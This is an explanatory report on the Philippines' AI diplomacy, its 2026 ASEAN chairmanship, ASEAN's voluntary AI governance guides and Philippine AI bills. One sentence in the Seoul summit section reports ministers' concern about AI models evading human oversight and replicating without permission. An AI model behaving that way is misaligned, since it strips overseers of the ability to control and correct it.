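# The Philippines' international stance on AI and its 2026 ASEAN chairmanship

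## How did the Philippines come to chair ASEAN in 2026, and what can a chair do?

The Philippines has dealt with artificial intelligence (AI) internationally through global forums, where it is one signatory among many, and through the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the regional bloc it chaired in 2026. In November 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of advanced AI agreed by 28 countries and the European Union. In January 2024 it promised to propose a legal framework on AI for Southeast Asia. Its year as chair was the obvious time to keep that promise, but the chair has modest powers, and the Philippines had not been due to hold the post in 2026.

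### The bloc and its rotating chair

ASEAN was founded in August 1967. Its eleven members are Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste (which joined in 2025) and Vietnam, and together they have about 700 million people. It has no legislature that can make laws for its members. A secretariat in Jakarta does the administrative work and the member governments make the decisions, under rules set out in the *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007). The highest body is the summit of heads of state or government, which meets twice a year.

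Below the summit, ASEAN divides its work into three "communities", usually called pillars. The political-security pillar covers foreign affairs, defence, law and transnational crime. The economic pillar covers trade, finance, energy and transport, and the socio-cultural pillar covers education, health, labour, culture and the environment. Each has a council of ministers, to which the specialised ministerial meetings report. An annex to the Charter lists the digital ministers' meeting under the economic pillar (ASEAN, 2007), but AI also comes up under the socio-cultural one. The chair's statement from the May 2026 summit in Cebu covers AI for small firms under the economic heading and AI in hospitals and classrooms under the socio-cultural heading (ASEAN, 2026).

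Under Article 31 of the ASEAN Charter, the chair passes each calendar year to the next member state in alphabetical order by English name. Indonesia held it in 2023, Laos in 2024 and Malaysia in 2025. Myanmar was due to chair in 2026 and the Philippines in 2027.

### How Myanmar's turn went to Manila

Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021. That April the ASEAN leaders, with the head of the junta present, agreed on the Five-Point Consensus: an end to violence, dialogue among all parties, mediation by an envoy of the ASEAN chair, humanitarian aid, and a visit by the envoy to meet everyone concerned. The junta did not carry it out. In their November 2022 review (ASEAN, 2022), the leaders invoked Article 7 of the ASEAN Charter, which makes the summit the supreme policy-making body, and Article 20, which sends any serious breach of the Charter to the summit for decision. They also limited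 Myanmar to non-political representatives at summits and foreign ministers' meetings.

ASEAN's leaders decided on the chair in Jakarta on 5 September 2023, in a second review published as a separate document (ASEAN, 2023). They declared themselves "gravely concerned by the lack of substantial progress" and listed what they had agreed as a result. Paragraph 15 states that the chairmanship in 2026 "shall be assumed by the Philippines", after which the alphabetical rotation continues "until a different decision is made". The paragraph itself gives no reason and does not name Myanmar. The document cites no article of the Charter that allows a member's turn to be skipped, and Article 31 contains no such exception. The leaders were probably relying on the summit's general authority, which they had invoked in 2022. The chair's statement for the whole summit records that they "endorsed" the review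 (ASEAN, 2023).

Reporters on the spot described Myanmar as stepping aside. The Jakarta Post reported in *Philippines steps in as ASEAN 2026 chair after troubled Myanmar opts out* (2023) that Myanmar had "opted to skip its turn", and Domingo (2023) wrote in *Philippines to host ASEAN Summit in 2026* that it had formally given up the chair. Yet the foreign ministry rejected the leaders' review, complaining that Myanmar's exclusion from the summit violated Article 5 of the Charter, on the equal rights of members (Eleven Myanmar, *Myanmar rejects the ASEAN leaders' review and decision*, 2023). These accounts are compatible, since a government can give up its turn and still object to the document that records this. It is harder to say how freely Myanmar gave up its turn.

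The Philippines seems to have accepted the chairmanship rather than bid for it. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. told the opening plenary that his country was "ready to take the helm", and Rappler reported that the Philippines had accepted a request to host a year early. Marcos gave no reason for the change, according to Interaksyon's *Philippines ready to chair ASEAN in 2026* (2023). Two weeks later, ASEAN's Secretary-General visited the foreign ministry in Manila to thank the Philippines for accepting, according to the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *ASEAN Secretary-General Thanks the Philippines for Accepting 2026 ASEAN Chairship* (2023).

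The switch moved the members after Myanmar in the alphabet up by a year. Singapore therefore chairs in 2027, the bloc's sixtieth anniversary, instead of the Philippines. If the order holds, Thailand follows in 2028. The leaders set no substitute year for Myanmar, so its next turn would apparently come when the rotation reaches it again in the mid-2030s. They could change that. In November 2026 they kept the restrictions on Myanmar but left open the possibility of gradually restoring its political representation if it made progress on the plan, according to Reuters' *ASEAN keeps Myanmar restrictions but opens path to political return* (2026).

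### What a chair can do

A chair starts its year with a theme and a list of intended results. The Charter does not spell out a power to set either. Article 32 only requires the chair to promote ASEAN's interests "through policy initiatives, coordination, consensus and cooperation", and chairs have established the rest through practice. The Philippines chose the theme "Navigating Our Future, Together" and drew up 19 Priority Economic Deliverables, the economic results it meant to achieve that year, including AI for small businesses. It also named four priorities for the socio-cultural pillar.

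This is where a chair can most easily serve its national interests. *Regional and Domestic Interests in the Philippines' ASEAN Agenda* (2025), a commentary by Jose Miguelito Enriquez published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, gives the example of Malaysia, which used its year as chair to present itself as a regional leader in AI and hosted an ASEAN AI summit. Enriquez expected Manila to tie its own plans for attracting AI investment to the regional agenda in much the same way.

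The chair also has the power to convene meetings. It hosts both regular summits, which in 2026 meant Cebu in May and Manila in November, and presides over any special ones. Its ministers chair the councils of the three pillars and the council of foreign ministers, which prepares the summits. Its ambassador chairs the committee of permanent representatives in Jakarta. The chair can also hold its own events. In February 2026, the Philippines hosted a forum in Cebu on working conditions in the platform economy, and the leaders later included a favourable line about it in their statement.

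The chair also does most of the drafting. Eleven Myanmar reported that in 2023 Indonesia, as chair, consulted even Myanmar, which was absent, on the draft of the Jakarta review. The Cebu statement opens "We, the Member States" and has 185 paragraphs, each of which all eleven governments had to accept. But the drafter still has an advantage, because removing a sentence once it has been proposed takes another government effort and goodwill.

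Under Article 32, the chair also represents ASEAN in relations with outside partners and offers its good offices in a crisis. In 2026 the Philippines submitted ASEAN's memorandum to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its foreign secretary, Theresa Lazaro, served as the chair's special envoy on Myanmar. The chair shares this role with the Secretary-General, who may also present ASEAN's views, and with individual members, which take turns coordinating relations with particular partners and co-chairing meetings with them.

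### What limits a chair

ASEAN decides by consensus, so a text passes only if no member objects. The Charter has two provisions for more flexibility, but both also require consensus. If members cannot agree, the summit may choose how to make the decision. Members may also apply an economic commitment on a flexible timetable, with some joining later (the "ASEAN Minus X" formula). A chair therefore has no casting vote and cannot override a member's objection. Unusually, the leaders approved the Myanmar review over the protest of a member they had excluded from the meeting. They would be unlikely to do the same in a dispute over how to regulate AI.

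The chair is also constrained by the principle of non-interference in members' internal affairs, set out in Article 2. Even with Myanmar, where ASEAN's leaders strongly condemned the violence, the measures they could enforce themselves concerned who attends and who chairs the bloc's meetings. A chair that wants common rules on AI has to persuade each government to change its domestic law.

Under Article 31, the country chairing ASEAN chairs the ministerial bodies only "where appropriate", and several of them follow their own rota. The digital ministers, who have the most direct responsibility for AI, met in Hanoi on 15 and 16 January 2026, two weeks into the Philippine chairmanship. Crowell & Moring's *ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting 2026* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, summarises the meeting. The ministers met under a separate theme, "ASEAN Adaptive: From Connectivity to Connected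 Intelligence". They adopted a Hanoi Digital Declaration, which calls for closer alignment of AI policies and joint work on safety, and a Digital Masterplan that sets the bloc's digital strategy until 2030. Malaysia's digital minister announced at the meeting that the secretariat of a new ASEAN AI Safety Network would be in Kuala Lumpur. The next meeting is in Brunei in January 2027, when Singapore will chair ASEAN.

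None of this put Vietnam at odds with the Philippines. Crowell & Moring found the agenda consistent with the Philippines' digital priorities, and the digital ministers report to the economic council, which a Philippine minister chaired. But ASEAN's five-year digital policy plan was finalized at a meeting where the Philippines was one of eleven countries, and by May the leaders could only commend its adoption. Much else was also decided in advance. The strategic plans for all three ASEAN pillars, which took effect in 2026, were drawn up during Malaysia's chairmanship, as RSIS noted, and the Philippines had to start carrying them out.

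The one-year term tightens all of these limits. On 17 November 2026 Marcos handed the chairmanship for 2027 to Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, who immediately announced a different theme, "deeper integration, wider partnerships", according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026). A proposal unfinished in November depends on the next chair's interest. ASEAN has felt this problem most over Myanmar, where each new chair brings a new envoy. In 2023 the leaders suggested that the past, present and incoming chairs consult one another, and in 2026 officials were still discussing a longer term for the envoy.

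### From "noted" to a treaty in force

Most of what ASEAN produces is soft law, meaning guidelines and declarations that state what members or companies should do but are not enforceable. ASEAN's voluntary 2024 AI guide is an example. Soft law needs no ratification, so it suits a chair with twelve months to show results. A binding agreement can take years, as RSIS observed of the bloc's negotiations on digital trade.

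The Charter does not rank ASEAN's texts, but the leaders use verbs consistently enough to provide a workable ranking. Except for the Charter, the examples below all come from ASEAN's Cebu statement.

| Wording or status | What it amounts to | Example | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noted | The leaders record a plan or report without approving it | A planned ASEAN Maritime Centre in the Philippines | No |
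| Welcomed | The leaders approve of a proposal or a step, which remains its sponsor's to carry out | A Philippine proposal for a hub to help small firms use AI | No |
| Adopted by ministers | A plan or guide becomes agreed policy in one field | Digital Masterplan 2026–2030 | No (soft law) |
| Adopted by leaders | Heads of government commit themselves politically | Leaders' Declaration on Maritime Cooperation | No (soft law) |
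| Treaty signed | The text is final, but members must still ratify it | Treaty on Extradition, signed in November 2025 | Not yet |
| Treaty in force | Enough members have ratified it under its own terms | The ASEAN Charter | Yes |

A chair's statement often mixes several of these in one paragraph. In Cebu, the leaders "welcomed" the 19 economic deliverables and, in the next sentence, "looked forward to" adopting a declaration on AI for small firms. "Looked forward to" ranks below everything on the scale because the leaders had not yet adopted the declaration. The statement, ASEAN (2026), is not a treaty, however firm its language. The Centre for International Law in Singapore lists its entry into force as "Not Applicable" in its database.

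The Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), ASEAN's treaty on digital trade, shows the stages an agreement passes through. In May 2026 the leaders looked forward to the end of the negotiations. In July, participants in the foreign ministers' meetings with outside partners welcomed the conclusion of the talks (ASEAN, 2026). The members signed the agreement in Manila on 14 November, with ratification to follow. Even after a treaty takes effect, the last stage of enforcing it is weak. Under Articles 26 and 27 of the Charter, a dispute that the ordinary procedures cannot resolve goes to the summit, and a complaint that a member has ignored a ruling may go there too. The summit decides by consensus, and the accused member ordinarily has a seat, so it can block a decision against itself.

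## What positions has the Philippines taken on AI in global forums?

The Philippines attended the first global summit on AI safety, which Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and signed the Bletchley Declaration. It has since endorsed several more international texts on AI, most of which require little of it. It has done the most on autonomous weapons, where it co-sponsored a draft treaty text and has lobbied other governments to negotiate binding rules.

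### The Bletchley Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a UK government policy paper, mainly concerns "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day, along with some narrower systems that could do harm. The signatories affirmed that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They also acknowledged that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the risks hard to predict.

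The governments committed to much milder steps in response. They "resolve" to work together to identify and understand the risks, act on them "as appropriate", support an international network of research on frontier safety, and keep talking. Each government would build its own risk-based policies, which could differ with national circumstances. The text contains no deadline, safety standard or penalty, and requires no country to pass a law. The signatories placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of frontier models, and the Philippines had no such developer. The passage welcoming policies to help developing countries build AI capacity was probably more useful to Manila.

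Ivan John Uy, secretary of the Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT), represented the Philippines at the Bletchley summit. Two weeks earlier, officials and business people met at the British embassy in Manila to discuss the summit. The Philippine objectives included training, data literacy, transparency and the exchange of knowledge, according to the UK government's *PH AI Leaders engage in roundtable with UK Ambassador*. Jocelle Batapa-Sigue, a DICT undersecretary, said the department was "eager to learn and collaborate" on standards and research. The department seems to have gone to Bletchley chiefly to learn, without a proposal of its own.

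Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore were the only ASEAN members to sign the declaration, as the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade noted at the time. The other members' absence is weak evidence of their views, because Britain invited only about 30 nations. New Zealand joined almost a year later, in October 2024, so late entry was possible. The official list, last updated in February 2025, includes no other ASEAN members.

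### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Uy also attended the next summit, in South Korea, where ministers from 27 countries, including the Philippines, and the European Union agreed on the Seoul Ministerial Statement on 22 May 2024. It is the most specific text on AI safety that the Philippines has signed. The ministers recognised their role in setting frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their own jurisdictions. They planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation. The capabilities that concerned them included helping non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, evading human oversight, and replicating without human permission. However, the ministers stated only an "ambition" to develop proposals before the next summit, and much of the statement concerns innovation and inclusion.

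The Philippines is not on the list of signatories that the French presidency issued in Paris on 11 February 2025 with the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The list includes Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and China. The United States and Britain did not sign, as The Brussels Times reported in *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). The Philippine absence is weak evidence of disagreement with the statement, because the list seems to have been prepared in haste (Estonia appears twice) and Philippine diplomats support the statement's main aims elsewhere, namely narrowing digital divides and helping developing countries build AI capacity.

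In New Delhi a year later, the Philippines was one of 90 countries to endorse the summit's declaration, along with the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. The declaration is about spreading the benefits of AI (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The participants "take note of" a charter on access to computing and other AI resources, a platform for sharing successful uses, and guidelines on retraining workers, nearly all of which they label voluntary. On security, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration does not mention frontier AI or catastrophic harm, the central concerns at Bletchley. Both the United States and China endorsed it, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026).

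| Summit | Philippines | Other ASEAN members | US and China | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Indonesia, Singapore | Both | Risks of frontier AI, shared research |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Signed | Indonesia, Singapore | US only | Thresholds for severe risk, innovation, inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | Not on the first list | Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand | China only | Access, sustainability, open AI |
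| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed | Cambodia, Indonesia, Myanmar, Singapore | Both | Voluntary schemes for access, skills and adoption |

Of these four lists, the Philippines appears on the same ones as the United States, while Indonesia and Singapore appear on all four. Four summits are too few to show that the Philippines was following the United States, and Philippine conduct at the United Nations suggests it was not.

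The summits also led to a standing review of the evidence, the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Thirty governments and three international bodies nominated an expert advisory panel for the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The DICT nominated Dominic Vincent Ligot for the Philippines, according to the telecoms magazine SAMENA Trends (2025). Ligot favoured a "soft and domain-specific approach" to regulating AI, with rules for particular sectors rather than one law for all of them.

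The Philippines was slower to nominate a panel member the second time. In July 2025, the UK government's panel list for the *International AI Safety Report* still showed "Awaiting nomination" for both the Philippines and Australia. The government seems to have filled the seat later, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes the Philippines among the countries with nominees on the panel. Panel members only give technical feedback and do not endorse any policy.

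### The UN panel and dialogue on AI

UN members agreed in September 2024 to create two AI bodies, neither of which can make rules. The 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and presents it to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The summary must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", according to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, an article from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy.

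The Philippines probably voted for the panel, which the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. According to the United Nations account of the meeting, the United States and Paraguay voted against it, and only Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Another 72 of the 193 members cast no vote, and the Philippines could have been one of them, but according to an agency report in the Inquirer, America's allies in Asia were among the supporters.

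Beyond that vote, the Philippines largely shares the position on the panel of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries it belongs to. Speaking for the bloc, Uruguay called for international frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in governing AI, and regretted that a vote had been forced.

The Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa co-chairs the panel with Bengio, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Ressa co-founded the news site Rappler. The Secretary-General recommended the panel's members as individuals, so her position is not evidence of government policy. In July 2026 the panel published a preliminary report that Ressa helped write. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to the Institute of Global Politics' *IGP in the News* (2026).

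### Autonomous weapons and military AI

The Philippines has wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, since at least 2022. That year, President Marcos called at the UN General Assembly for legal rules against the weaponization of AI. By October, the Philippines and a group of like-minded states had submitted a draft "Protocol VI" to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, according to the Philippine Mission's statement to the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The convention restricts particular kinds of weapons through separate protocols, and its members, like ASEAN's, decide by consensus.

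The Philippines has proposed banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. At a regional conference in Costa Rica in 2023, the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs said that people must keep meaningful control over a weapon throughout its life and that the weapon must comply with international law. Under the proposal, states should never develop an autonomous weapon that fails either requirement, and should regulate other weapons with autonomous functions according to their risks. In September 2023, the foreign secretary, Enrique Manalo, asked the UN General Assembly to start negotiations on binding rules, BusinessMirror (2023) reported.

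In December 2023 the Philippines hosted a meeting of Indo-Pacific governments in Manila on autonomous weapons. In *Welcome Remarks*, Manalo said that the Philippines and fourteen other countries had proposed a protocol "outlawing fully autonomous weapon systems", and called it a viable way to reach a treaty by 2026, the UN Secretary-General's target. The meeting's practical aim was to help each government prepare the views that a resolution then before the UN General Assembly invited states to submit to the Secretary-General. Manalo did not expect the region to agree on a single position. The Assembly adopted the resolution, its first on autonomous weapons, on 22 December 2023 with 152 states in favour, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2024). Manalo also used the speech to ask for votes for a Philippine seat on the Security Council in 2027–2028.

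Stop Killer Robots later commended the Philippines, along with Sierra Leone and Austria, for hosting such conferences. By October 2024, the campaign group counted more than 120 states in favour of negotiating a binding treaty. The Philippines therefore shares the majority position on a treaty, but only fifteen countries backed the draft protocol that Manalo described.

Its diplomats have since extended the argument from weapons to military AI in general. Manila co-sponsored the General Assembly's December 2024 resolution on AI in the military domain. At an informal meeting of Security Council members in April 2025, a Philippine diplomat argued that existing international law covers military AI throughout its life cycle. Mapula (2025), in *Arria-Formula Meeting on "Harnessing Safe, Inclusive, Trustworthy AI"*, also supported principles of behaviour for armed forces but added that such guidelines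 "should not impede" binding rules. This caveat matters because governments that dislike treaties can offer voluntary principles as a substitute.

Two statements to the First Committee in October 2025 maintained this position. Lora-Santos (2025), the deputy permanent representative, urged states to develop "binding measures" on military AI and a universal treaty on autonomous weapons. Ten days later, Mapula (2025) said that the expert talks under the weapons convention must produce the elements of such a treaty. Neither diplomat repeated the 2026 target, which the Philippines had backed less than two years earlier. The country still wanted a treaty but apparently no longer expected to meet that target.

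### Between Washington and Beijing

On 16 April 2026 the Philippines joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure the supply chain for AI and computer chips, from minerals and energy to frontier models. The State Department launched the group in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Trade Undersecretary Ceferino Rodolfo signed it for the Philippines, according to the broadcaster DZRH (2026). Le (2026) reported in *Trump's Philippines Visit Sparks Protests Over US-led Pax Silica Project* that the declaration had 25 signatories by November 2026, that Taiwan took part without signing, and that China was excluded.

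The attraction is mainly industrial. Philippine factories assemble, test and package chips, at the cheaper end of the business, and the country has large reserves of nickel. Membership came with plans for a 4,000-acre industrial hub at New Clark City, north of Manila, which the government estimates could attract up to $70 billion in investment and create up to 200,000 jobs. Le also reports objections that the hub would need up to 3 gigawatts of electricity and 65 to 90 million litres of water a day at full operation, and that campaigners fear it will displace indigenous Aeta communities. The state agency in charge denies that it will displace them and says that the land will stay under Philippine ownership and jurisdiction and that investors can only lease it.

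The framework for the hub remained unsigned after President Trump's visit in November 2026, and Marcos said that Pax Silica had not been on the agenda, according to Docot (2026), in *Marcos: Pax Silica signing not part of Trump's visit agenda*. The Philippines is a member of Pax Silica but has no agreement yet on its largest project. Smith (2026) wrote in *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal* that trade officials still hoped to sign a framework by the end of the year. The White House did announce a separate cloud-computing partnership, including a plan to modernise the Philippine defence cloud.

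Smith regards Pax Silica as a form of AI governance because decisions about who supplies the inputs and who controls the technology shape who can build AI, long before a regulator examines a model. This argument is partly persuasive, but the group works through investment rules and industrial agreements, not safety standards for models. Joining it is evidence of which partners Manila has chosen, but very little evidence of how it wants governments to regulate AI.

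The choice of partners has a military background. Marcos planned to use Trump's visit to press for stronger US commitments in the South China Sea, where China and the Philippines have rival claims, according to Interaksyon's *Trump lauds defense alliance with Philippines ahead of China talks* (2026). The Australian Institute of International Affairs argued in *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity* that Pax Silica, if it succeeds, could limit China's technological expansion and free its members from Chinese economic pressure. But Cathleen De Guzman, who leads a domestic network against the project, told Le that the Philippines "is being dragged into the wars between capitalist countries".

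China has its own plans for governing AI, notably its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and its 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. Manalo, Mapula and Lora-Santos mentioned neither in the speeches described above. The Philippines has joined China in broad statements on AI, such as the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations and the Group of 77's joint positions, but this falls well short of supporting a Chinese plan.

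### How well the positions fit together

Philippine officials raise development as an aim in almost every forum. Manalo told the Manila meeting on weapons that developing countries must have "equitable access" to AI, and Mapula used a debate on international security to ask for help in closing the AI divide. Finance Secretary Frederick Go made a commercial case on 15 November 2026, calling for regional cooperation to win a larger share of investment in AI and chips, as Magsaysay (2026) reported in *Go pushes bigger Philippine role in global AI, chip race*. Go also asked for transparency, safeguards, reliable power and predictable policy.

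On the safety of civilian AI, the Philippines has done little globally beyond signing declarations. It accepted the texts of the Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi summits, none of which identifies a Philippine proposal, and nominated an expert to comment on a report. House Speaker Martin Romualdez's offer of binding rules for civilian AI, made in Davos in January 2024, was regional. The Philippines has been more active on weapons. Since 2022, the president, the foreign secretary and several diplomats have asked for a treaty in much the same terms, and the country has supported the request by drafting text and hosting meetings.

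This unevenness probably comes partly from different agencies handling different issues. The DICT went to the Bletchley and Seoul summits, the foreign ministry has run the campaign on weapons, and a trade official signed the Pax Silica declaration. Each agency has been fairly consistent within its own field.

The Philippines' security alignment may conflict with its other positions. It calls for equitable access for all countries but belongs to a group that excludes China, though a government can reasonably want both wider access and suppliers it trusts. A clearer test is when Washington opposes something that most developing countries want, as it did with the UN scientific panel, although supporting the panel required almost nothing of countries. The Philippines did not join the United States in voting against the panel, and two months later it joined Pax Silica.

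## What did Manila contribute to ASEAN's AI guidelines, and what became of its plan for regional law?

In Southeast Asia, the Philippines has backed both voluntary and binding rules for civilian AI. It and the other ASEAN members approved a voluntary guide in February 2024, and ASEAN added a volume on generative AI a year later. Two weeks before the first guide came out, the Speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives promised to bring ASEAN a legal framework. The Philippines had little visible influence on the guides. The legal framework was its own idea, but it seems never to have become an ASEAN text.

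### The 2024 guide and who wrote it

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in Singapore on 2 February 2024, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. The guide (ASEAN, 2024) is for organisations that build or use "traditional" AI, meaning systems that classify data or make predictions and recommendations. It does not cover military uses. Adoption is voluntary, and the guide does not replace national law. The idea came from ASEAN's previous digital masterplan, which called for regional guidance on best practice.

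Singapore probably led the work of drafting the guide. The guide has the same four areas of practice as Singapore's 2020 Model AI Governance Framework. Three of its six case studies come from Singapore, as do many of the tools and training courses it lists.

The Philippines appears to have been one of ten participants. The visible Philippine material in the guide is the Data Privacy Act of 2012, which appears in a list of national privacy laws, and a case study from the Aboitiz Group, a Philippine conglomerate. The case study describes the company's own procedures and is not a government contribution to the rules. Manila may well have commented on drafts, as any member could, but the accounts of the guide's adoption do not credit it with any provision.

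The guide is based on seven principles, general enough for ten very different governments to accept: transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, human-centricity, privacy and data governance, accountability and integrity, and robustness and reliability.

The four areas of practice are more concrete. The first, internal governance, covers who is responsible for an organisation's AI. This could involve an ethics committee, though the guide says that may be too much for a small firm. The second is how much control people keep over the system's decisions. The third, operations management, covers everything from collecting data to monitoring the system after release, and the fourth covers what to tell customers and staff. An annex turns these into a self-assessment questionnaire for companies.

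### Matching human control to risk

An organisation estimates how likely the system is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be, then uses the resulting level of risk to decide how much control people should keep.

| Risk | Human involvement | Who decides | Example in the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Human-in-the-loop | A person, using the system's output as advice | Predicting a patient's medical condition |
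| Medium | In the loop or over the loop, depending on the system and industry | A person, or the system under a supervisor who can step in | A self-driving mode in which the driver stays ready to take over |
| Minimal | Human-out-of-the-loop | The system | Recommending products to shoppers |

The scheme is clear at the extremes but vague in between. A system counts as high risk if its potential harm is severe "and/or" probable, so a tool that often causes trivial annoyance could get the same rating as one that in rare cases causes a death. The guide also lets organisations consider whether harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible. In high-speed trading, for instance, nobody could approve each decision in time.

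The Philippine case study describes how Aboitiz, whose businesses include power, banking and food, reviews AI projects, but it doesn't describe any particular AI system. The company assesses a project's risks before development and again before deployment, and a committee of senior managers vets all AI-related decisions.

A bank might want software to score applications for small business loans. A wrongful refusal could leave a shopkeeper without a livelihood, so the harm is severe. Its probability depends partly on the data, because if most past borrowers were salaried workers in Manila, the software may score market traders in the provinces inaccurately, a flaw known as representation bias. The bank would therefore treat the system as high risk and keep a person in the loop, with the software producing a score and a loan officer making the decision. The officer has to understand what drove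 the score and avoid approving it out of habit. The bank would also compare results across groups of applicants, keep monitoring after launch, disclose its use of AI and offer a way to complain. For an app that only suggests savings accounts, the bank could let the software act alone.

Under the guide, the bank itself would define harm, estimate it and choose the level of control, and nobody outside the bank would check any of this. If the bank rated the lending software as minimal risk, it would not break any ASEAN rule, although Philippine privacy law would still protect the applicants' data.

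### Generative AI and the safety network

The first guide left generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, mostly for later. It listed six risks: mistakes and anthropomorphism (treating software as human), disinformation, deepfakes and fraud, infringement of intellectual property, loss of privacy, and embedded bias. ASEAN (2025) took these up in an expanded guide, written for policymakers more than for companies. Its recommendations fall into nine areas:

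- accountability
- data
- trusted development and deployment
- incident reporting
- testing and assurance
- security
- content provenance, meaning ways to trace where content came from
- research on safety and alignment
- AI for the public good

The expanded guide also discusses the "frontier and systemic risks" of highly advanced models, but only as a matter for future consideration, because such models were not yet widespread in ASEAN. The Philippines had endorsed a much more urgent view of these risks at Bletchley fourteen months earlier. It either did not press its neighbours to adopt that view or did not persuade them.

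The Philippine contribution to this second text is just as hard to identify. IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, lists the expanded guide among the working group's projects in *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*. The 2024 guide had proposed this group, with representatives from every member state, so Manila presumably had one seat in it. Three of the expanded guide's four case studies come from Vietnam, Thailand and Singapore, and the fourth covers the consulting firm Accenture across the region.

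Malaysia championed the next step, the ASEAN AI Safety Network, as one of its Priority Economic Deliverables for 2025 (MyDIGITAL, a government agency, *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety*, 2025). ASEAN's leaders adopted the founding declaration in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). The network is supposed to spread good practice, build skills, support research and work with industry and outside partners (US-ASEAN Business Council, *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026*, 2025). It also pools expertise for ASEAN's digital officials and the working group (CADE, *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*), but none of these tasks involves regulating companies or governments.

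The digital ministers endorsed the declaration in January 2026, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026). It is unclear whether the network's secretariat had begun work by the end of the Philippines' year as chair. The Philippines belongs to the network as an ASEAN member and has no known special role in it.

### The promise in Davos and the bill behind it

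At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, House Speaker Martin Romualdez said the Philippines would present a legal framework for AI, based on its own draft legislation, when it chaired ASEAN in 2026. Reuters' *Philippines to propose ASEAN AI regulatory framework, house speaker says* dates his remarks to 17 January, and the Manila Bulletin's *PH to propose AI legal framework for ASEAN* (2024) dates them to 18 January. Romualdez called the framework a "gift to the ASEAN" and said regulation would help growth by letting the region make the most of generative AI. BusinessWorld's *Philippines to propose ASEAN AI regulatory framework, House speaker says* quotes his remarks at more length.

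The promise was weak from the start because a Speaker leads one chamber of the legislature, while the president and the ministries negotiate in ASEAN.

Romualdez did not name the draft in the remarks these outlets quoted. The most likely candidate is a bill that Representatives Keith Micah Tan and Juan Carlos Atayde filed in the 19th Congress, which sat from 2022 to 2025. The Philippine House of Representatives' *HB-00013* (2025), which Romualdez and two colleagues filed on 30 June 2025, credits Tan and Atayde in its explanatory note. If he meant Tan and Atayde's bill, the "gift" would have been far stricter than ASEAN's guide.

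House Bill 13 would give every Filipino five rights: protection from unsafe AI, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, privacy, knowledge of when and how a system is in use, and a remedy when it goes wrong. Much of the wording comes from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House issued in 2022 as non-binding advice. The bill would also forbid employers to base decisions solely on AI outputs, and it would ban autonomous weapons, in line with Philippine policy at the United Nations.

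An Artificial Intelligence Board of six government agencies would enforce the rules. It could investigate on its own initiative, demand documents, inspect premises, appoint auditors to examine algorithms, and impose fines. A separate council of experts would set policy and write a code of ethics for developers. The shopkeeper whose loan the bank refused could ask for an explanation and for a person to reconsider her case, and the Board could punish the bank if it had discriminated.

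But the Board would have to act unanimously, so any one agency, including the intelligence service, could block a fine. A regional version would have been even harder to run because ASEAN has no inspectors of its own, so each member would have needed to create and fund a regulator with similar powers.

### AI bills in the Philippine Congress

Romualdez's model never became law in the Philippines. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the 20th Congress had to begin again in July 2025. Members had filed about 40 AI bills in the House and seven in the Senate by June 2026, according to Rappler's *How AI governance is taking shape in the Philippines* (2026).

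Barbers' bill, *An Act Promoting the Development and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a single authority to both promote and regulate AI. The Philippine House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Code of the Philippines* would cover the import and sale of AI as well as its development. *From principles to practice* (Ferrer and Tupaz, 2026) describes two other bills, House Bills 2827 and 3195, which set out five AI rights.

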